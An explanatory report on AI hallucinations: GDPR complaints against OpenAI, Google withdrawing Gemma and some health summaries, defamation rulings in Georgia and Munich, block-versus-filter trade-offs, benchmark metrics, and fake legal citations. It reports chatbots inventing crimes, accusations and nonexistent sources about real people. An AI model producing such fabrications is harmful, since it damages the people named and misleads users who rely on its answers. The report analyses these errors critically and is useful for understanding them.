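The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI under this rule. The first, in 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts. A language model generates a date from weights that also store many other facts, so it has no separate entry for each person that an employee could edit.

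The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Euronews (2025) reports that the story was false but included his home town and the correct number and sex of his children. These true details identified him and may have made the rest more believable.

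noyb (2025) filed the complaint with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025, citing the accuracy rule in Article 5(1)(d). Holmen also wants the authority to fine OpenAI, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. noyb's objection to blocking is that it hides false data without correcting it. Its lawyer also rejects warnings as a substitute. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*, the lawyer argues that people have a right to have false data changed, and that a small disclaimer is not enough.

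ChatGPT has since stopped producing the false story about Holmen. noyb's explanation, according to heise online, is that ChatGPT can now search the internet. A search gives the model better text to base its answer on but does not change the model itself, so the story might return if ChatGPT answered without searching.

Both complaints are allegations, and the March 2025 reports describe no ruling on either. Regulators can be slow. TechCrunch's *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* (2025) noted that Poland's authority had still not decided a ChatGPT complaint it had been investigating since September 2023. A finding against OpenAI could lead to a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, and could also settle whether blocking satisfies the accuracy rule.

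### Google withdraws a model and some health summaries

In 2025, Google removed its open model Gemma from AI Studio, a website for trying out Google's models. Someone had asked Gemma whether US Senator Marsha Blackburn had been accused of rape. Blackburn wrote in a letter published by her office that Gemma invented an accusation from a 1987 campaign and supported it with links to news articles that did not exist. There was no such accusation, and her campaign was in 1998.

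Google did not answer the letter directly at first. Instead, it posted on X about non-developers using Gemma in AI Studio to ask factual questions, Android Authority reports. Google said it had never intended Gemma for that use, according to Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim*, and kept the model available to developers through an API. The removal reduced the number of people likely to see Gemma's false claims, but it did not change the model.

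Blackburn describes Google's later reply in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), a press release from her office. By her account, Google called such hallucinations unavoidable in all large language models and considered the removal sufficient, and she disputes both points.

In a narrower withdrawal in January 2026, Google removed some of its AI Overviews, the summaries it shows above search results (Gregory, 2026, *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*, The Guardian). A Guardian investigation had found misleading medical advice in the summaries, including one that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts called the opposite of good advice.

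Two of the affected searches were for the normal ranges of liver blood tests and liver function tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* confirmed that these searches no longer produced overviews. But IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reported that slightly reworded versions still could. Google told reporters that it does not comment on individual removals and that it acts when overviews lack context or break its policies.

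The liver summaries also contained a kind of error that a claim filter could miss. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* explains that they gave ranges of numbers without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so a sick person might conclude that a result was healthy. A web page may well list the same numbers, in which case a grounding check would pass them. Removing the summary prevents this harm for that exact search, and the user can still open the ordinary results.

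### Walters v. OpenAI: a reader who did not believe the answer

Courts have begun to decide how much warnings and controls protect a company when its chatbot makes a false accusation. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a false summary in which the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of this. He sued OpenAI for defamation in the US state of Georgia in 2023.

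According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the court first refused to dismiss the case and did not explain why. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, stresses that Cason gave three independent reasons.

The first reason was that the answer did not defame Walters, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. As evidence, Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) cites OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can be inaccurate and Riehl's admission that he did not believe the answer. The second reason was that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and the third was that he could not recover damages.

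OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucinations mattered when the court considered whether the company was at fault. Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, says it argued that OpenAI was not even negligent, because OpenAI leads the industry in reducing hallucinations and warns users about those that remain. The firm says the judge adopted all its arguments. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, confirms that the court gave weight to both the warnings and industry practice.

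Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case was too weak to be much of a guide to future ones. If warnings alone protected companies, he adds, nobody could win a lawsuit of this kind. The ruling does not establish that they do, since the only known reader doubted the answer. The question would be harder if an employer believed a false accusation and rejected a job applicant because of it. AEI (2025) views the decision more favourably, arguing that it encourages companies to warn users and to reduce errors.

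### The Munich ruling: a company's own words

A regional court in Munich ruled against Google on 28 May 2026 in a case about AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026). Two publishers objected to what Google showed when someone searched for one company's name and the German word for a fraud scheme, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. In January 2026, the overviews stated that there were signs of fraud, described subscription traps and bills for phone calls that had never taken place, and linked the publishers to disreputable companies.

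None of the linked pages made that connection. The first source was a law firm's warning about another business and did not mention the publishers. The publishers also supplied a sworn statement that no connection existed, and Google offered no substantial evidence against it. The court therefore treated the claim as untrue.

Google argued that it only displayed other people's information and was responsible only for obvious violations that had been reported to it. The court rejected this argument because the overviews contained conclusions with their own wording and structure. The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements, so the legal protection for search engines and hosting services did not apply.

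The court also found it irrelevant that users could follow the links and check, because the overviews were complete statements that gave no hint of being unreliable. It added that if users had to check every link, the overviews would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for them.

The judges also noted that Google could compare an overview with the pages behind it, which is what a grounding check does. A working check should have flagged the link to the other companies, because no source supported it. The court left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained by email and through Google's online form.

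By the time of the hearing, the same search produced different overviews, which warned users not to confuse the publisher with the other business. The court still saw a risk of repetition because Google had not made a binding promise to stop and its algorithms might generate the old claims again. The court can now fine Google up to €250,000 for each violation of the order.

The publishers lost on two points. They failed to prove that a claim about their working with a debt collector was false, and they objected to a statement that the overviews did not contain and that readers could at most have inferred. The ruling is a preliminary injunction, and Google told reporters that it was not yet final, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026)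 reports that Google plans to appeal.

According to etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026), an earlier order from a regional court in Hamburg, dated 29 September 2025, prohibited Google from showing an overview that had invented harsh customer criticism of a company. Google had ignored the company's request to delete the claim. The court did not hold Google liable for every error, but it required Google to act once someone had shown that a statement was false.

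The German rulings do not directly contradict *Walters*, because Walters wanted damages and had to prove fault, while the Munich publishers wanted Google to stop and did not have to prove it. A warning may help a company show that it was careful and may affect how a reader understands an answer, but it does not stop the false statement from appearing again.

### When is a block worth its cost?

Suppose people ask a chatbot 1,000 questions that mention a certain mayor, and 20 of the answers repeat a false accusation while the other 980 are useful. Blocking the name prevents all 20 errors but loses all 980 useful answers, or 49 for each error avoided. Suppose instead that a claim filter catches 90% of the false accusations and wrongly stops 10% of the useful answers. It loses 98 useful answers, or about 5 for each error avoided, but lets two false accusations through.

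For most errors, the claim filter is clearly better than blocking a name. A false report of a serious crime may be an exception, because even two repetitions could lead to someone losing a job, and a company under a court order has to prevent every repetition. Retraining a model takes longer than blocking a name and does not guarantee that the claim won't return. A block is a reasonable emergency measure because a company can add a name to a list within minutes.

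A block reliably stops only what its rule matches. ChatGPT's rule caught even a reversed name, but the API did not apply it, and Google's removal of overviews missed reworded health questions. A broader rule would catch more wordings but also block more true answers. For example, removing overviews from every search about the liver would also remove accurate ones.

As the model improves, a block, like a claim filter, removes more useful answers for each error it prevents. If false accusations about the mayor fell from 20 to 2 per 1,000 answers, the name block would remove 499 useful answers for each false accusation it prevented. The company would have to test the model without the block to notice this improvement, because users would see only the error message.

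## How much have error rates fallen in deployed models?

OpenAI reports that its 2026 models make 37% to 66% fewer false statements than the models they replaced. Independent tests also find large drops in error rates, but much of that improvement comes from models declining more questions. In one February 2026 test of long answers to difficult questions, the best system made unsupported claims about 30% of the time, even with web search.

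### What OpenAI reports

GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default model in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), it produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on high-stakes prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. On difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims. Both figures come from OpenAI's internal evaluations.

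The post gives no starting rates, so the share of false claims could have fallen from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of prompts or say whether the models could search the web during the test.

The number of false claims also falls when answers get shorter, and OpenAI describes the new model's responses as tighter, though without a loss of substance. Suppose the old model made 20 claims per answer, two of them false, and the new one makes 14. A 52.5% cut in false claims leaves 0.95 per answer, so the share of claims that are false falls from 10% to 6.8%, a reduction of about a third.

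The flagged conversations may also favour the new model. The post doesn't say which model gave the flagged answers. If it was GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI was testing that model on conversations where it was known to fail, and almost any other model would look better on them.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether some algebra is right, and both GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant begin by wrongly approving it. Both then find that the solution doesn't fit the equation. GPT-5.3 Instant answers that there is no solution, while GPT-5.5 Instant identifies the faulty step and solves the equation. The newer model's answer is better, but a claim-level check would still count its opening verdict as false.

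OpenAI published actual hallucination rates for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, but they changed within hours. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post, *GPT‑6 Astra*. The first copies gave rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a fall of 66%. A copy from later that afternoon gave 2% and 9.4%, a fall of 79%. The original figures were back by the next evening.

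OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version and test setup. Noise of two points hardly matters for a score of 60%, but it is about half of a 4.2% error rate.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that Astra's system card gives barely any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of test items. That number would help readers judge how much chance could have affected the 4.2% figure. With 500 independent items, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.8 percentage points either way, and with 5,000 it would be about 0.6. OpenAI also notes that its scores are the best achieved at any effort setting, so the version most people use in ChatGPT may score slightly differently.

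OpenAI disclosed more in 2025, when it published the shares of correct answers, errors and abstentions for gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA.

### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that records abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous ones. The researchers tested the questions on leading models to make sure they were hard enough.

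One question asks for the heating value of a kind of coke, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partially correct and 28.0 as wrong. The models have no web search or other tools, and the prompt states that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade the answers because its grades matched those of human graders more often than did those of the other models they tried.

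Let c, p, i and a be the shares of responses that are correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstentions. The benchmark's two main measures are:

index = 100 × (c − i)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index is the score derived earlier with a one-point penalty for errors, and it runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers and abstentions combined. A model that gets 50% of questions right and 5% wrong, and abstains on 45%, has a hallucination rate of 5/50, or 10%. Its wrong answers make up 5% of all its responses, including abstentions, and 9% of the answers it attempted.

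Under this definition, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91%, but this does not mean that nine in ten of its answers were false. It was also the most accurate model that Artificial Analysis had tested, according to Vice's *Google’s Gemini 3 Flash is smart, fast, and weirdly dishonest*.

The hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, can rise even when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50% of questions right, gets 25% wrong, and abstains on 25%. Its hallucination rate is 50%. It then learns the answers to most of the questions it used to skip, so it gets 70% right, gets 25% wrong, and abstains on 5%. Its rate is now 83%, though it makes no more errors than before.

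A low hallucination rate doesn't require knowledge either. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis's 2026 leaderboard listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A program that always abstained would have a rate of 0%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a program would also have scored 0 on their index, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in their first test.

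### Independent results from 2025 and 2026

The next table combines Jackson and colleagues' results with those from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as of the start of November 2026. Where Artificial Analysis gives only two of the measures, the others are calculated from those two using the formulas above. The "neither" column contains abstentions and partially correct answers.

| Model | Version | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Index |
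|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Claude 4.1 Opus led the first test with an index of 5. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. It gave more correct answers than any 2025 model in the table and made far fewer errors. The real gain is probably larger, because version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

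Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude 4.5 Haiku both got about 22% of questions wrong, on different versions of the test. Fable's hallucination rate is 69% and Haiku's is 26%, but Fable answered four times as many questions correctly. Haiku's rate is lower because it abstained on most of the questions it couldn't answer, which doesn't mean users would see fewer false answers.

Which of the two 2026 models is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Fable gave about nine more correct answers per hundred questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Fable scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a correct one. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, 4%, but its index was outside the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

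Artificial Analysis found little sign that developers had raised these scores by training on the published part of the question set. Across 86 models, scores on public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average.

A bigger limitation is that the prompt tells every model that an abstention is better than an error, which few users do. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining when Kalai and colleagues told it that errors carried no penalty, so a model's rate on AA-Omniscience may not match its rate in ordinary conversation. The table also shows leading models, most of them at high effort settings, and companies' free models may do worse.

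### Long conversations with and without web search

*HalluHard* (2026) tests models in conversations closer to professional use, starting from 950 questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and adds two follow-up questions, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Early mistakes can therefore affect later answers, which single-question tests cannot measure.

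The benchmark scores individual claims rather than whole answers. A claim counts as a hallucination if its reference fails the check or doesn't support the claim's content, so even a true claim is a hallucination if the cited page doesn't contain it.

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest failure rate of the systems tested, at about 30% of its claims. Without search, its rate was about 60%. GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search had a rate of 38.2%. Anthropic has since released several newer models, so these figures don't describe current versions of Claude.

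*HalluHard* also found that the hallucination rate varied significantly with the model's capacity, its reasoning effort, the type of data and the point in the conversation. A single percentage for a model therefore depends heavily on which conversations the researchers chose.

### Two rates for the same model

OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate at 4.2%. In the same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) put it at 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures for Astra can be right because they measure different things.

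| Result | Date | Questions | Tools | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant, 52.5% fewer | May 2026 | OpenAI's high-stakes prompts | not stated | change in the number of false claims |
| GPT-6 Astra, 4.2% | September 2026 | OpenAI's internal test | little disclosed | little disclosed |
| GPT-6 Astra, 51% | September 2026 | AA-Omniscience | none | wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct |
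| Claude Opus 4.5, about 30% | February 2026 | HalluHard | web search | failed claims as a share of claims checked |
| Claude Opus 4.5, about 60% | February 2026 | HalluHard | none | failed claims as a share of claims checked |

Part of the gap between Astra's two rates comes from their different denominators. The 51% rate on AA-Omniscience covers only the questions Astra did not answer correctly. If Astra answered 54% correctly, that rate equals about 23% of all questions. The remaining difference must come from the tests themselves. AA-Omniscience questions are designed so that only an expert would know the answers, but OpenAI has disclosed too little about its test to compare the difficulty.

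Whether an error rate counts answers or claims matters as much as the denominator. A model with errors in 4.2% of its answers would be far more reliable than one with errors in 4.2% of its claims, because a long answer contains many claims and any of them could be wrong.

### More knowledge, more abstention or more searching

A model's error rate can fall because it has learned more facts, because it looks up more answers, or because it declines more questions. Better knowledge and successful searches give users more correct answers, whereas declining spares them wrong answers but sometimes withholds correct ones.

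Artificial Analysis' results for Astra can be used to estimate roughly how much of the improvement came from knowledge and how much from abstention. Accuracy rose by four points as the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%. The announcement doesn't give the accuracy itself, so the calculation below assumes that Sol answered 50% of the questions correctly.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
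|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 54% | +4 |
| Wrong | 46% | 23.5% | −22.5 |
| Abstained or partially correct | 4% | 22.5% | +18.5 |

Errors fell by 22.5 points, while correct answers rose by four. About four-fifths of the net reduction therefore came from abstentions and partial answers, and the share is similar if Sol's accuracy was anywhere between 40% and 60%. Artificial Analysis points out that Astra's improvement did not reduce its accuracy. That is true of total accuracy, though Astra might have got a few more questions right by guessing.

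The earlier experiment with GPT-5-mini gives an idea of how many correct answers Astra lost by being more cautious. When GPT-5-mini had to guess, it correctly answered about 9% of the questions it had previously skipped. At the same success rate, Astra would have lost about 1.7 correct answers per hundred questions and avoided about 17 errors, or about one correct answer lost for every ten errors avoided. That would be a very good trade-off, but the estimate is rough because the models and questions differ.

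A model that answers more questions correctly does not always give fewer wrong answers. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the benchmark with an index of 13, and its accuracy was 14 points above Grok 4's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Those figures imply that it got about 53% of questions right and 40% wrong. Grok 4 had got 39% wrong. Gemini 3 Pro abstained much less than Grok 4, so its users would have seen about as many false answers despite its higher accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4's high accuracy might come from its size, since Elon Musk had said that it has 3 trillion parameters, but attributed the Claude models' lead that month to their low hallucination rates.

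Search is the easiest of the three to isolate, because researchers can turn it off without changing the model. In HalluHard, search halved Opus 4.5's hallucination rate. But a company can lower its product's error rate just by having the model search more often. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time without search and 4% of the time with it. If it searches for 20% of questions, its overall error rate is 8.8%. If an update raises that share to 60%, the overall rate falls to 6.4%, a reduction of 27%, even though the model is no more accurate with or without search than before.

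Better decisions about when to use web search may have contributed to GPT-5.5 Instant's factuality gains. OpenAI lists them among the model's improvements but doesn't say how much they contributed.

### Can the gains be credited to rewards or filters?

Astra's results resemble the effect of a ternary reward in experiments. When Wei and colleagues replaced a correctness-only reward with a ternary one, Llama's error rate halved, mostly because the model abstained more. But supervised training on "I don't know" answers or a hidden consistency filter could produce the same pattern, so outsiders can't tell from the results which method was used.

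OpenAI's published results don't establish whether reinforcement learning or output filters reduced errors. The GPT-5.5 Instant post reports lower error counts but doesn't attribute them to any training method or filter. Even a full account of the training might not identify the cause, because a new model usually differs from its predecessor in several ways at once, including its pretraining data, rewards and use of tools.

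Benchmarks may also miss some filters. Artificial Analysis labels the models on its charts that have no public API, so it apparently tests the rest through their APIs. Its results would not reflect a filter that a company adds only to its app, as OpenAI seems to have done with the blocked names in ChatGPT, but a model's score would include the effect of any filter inside the API.

The best evidence that rewards reduce errors therefore still comes from open models, where researchers trained two copies of the same model and changed only the reward. Companies could provide similar evidence by publishing the shares of correct answers, errors and abstentions before and after each training stage, with filters on and off.

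### Invented citations in court

The best-known record of hallucinations outside tests is a database of court decisions kept by Damien Charlotin, who teaches law at HEC Paris. Apart from a few judgment calls, it includes only cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on made-up material. Most involve citations of decisions that don't exist. Others involve false quotations or misrepresentations of real decisions.

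The count has grown quickly. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), Charlotin's page, and Vaquill, a company blog that recorded the total in October 2026.

| Date | Cases | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Late May 2025 | 129 | |
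| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 8 May 2026 | 1,398 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.1 |

This growth could come from wider use of AI, even if models have become more accurate. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the database, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI. If that number rose from 10,000 to 40,000 while the share with an invented citation fell from 1% to 0.5%, the number of bad filings would double, from 100 to 200. Heise's *AI hallucinations in court*, citing the US broadcaster NPR, reports that more and more lawyers use AI for court documents.

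The steadier pace in 2026 doesn't show that models have improved, either. Lawyers may be checking citations more carefully, or Charlotin may be finding a smaller share of the cases. Some courts have also changed their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes one such rule, which requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. This can keep false citations from reaching a judge even if models invent as many as before. But opposing lawyers and judges now know what to look for, which raises the count.

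The cases also provide little information about particular models. In early May 2026, the database listed a possible AI tool for only four of its 50 most recent decisions. Courts also rule some time after the filings, so a 2026 ruling may concern a model that its developer has already replaced.

The consequences of these errors are clearer than their rate. In a May 2026 case over invented citations involving both a prosecutor and a judge, Georgia's Supreme Court suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and vacated the trial court's order. A Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders on AI use, formal ethics opinions and training courses for lawyers.

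Measuring a rate requires a fixed set of questions. Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's report of their 2025 article. Three of the four database entries that named a tool, all decisions from late April 2026, listed products sold for legal research. Lawyers therefore cannot assume that a specialised tool with access to real decisions will cite them correctly.
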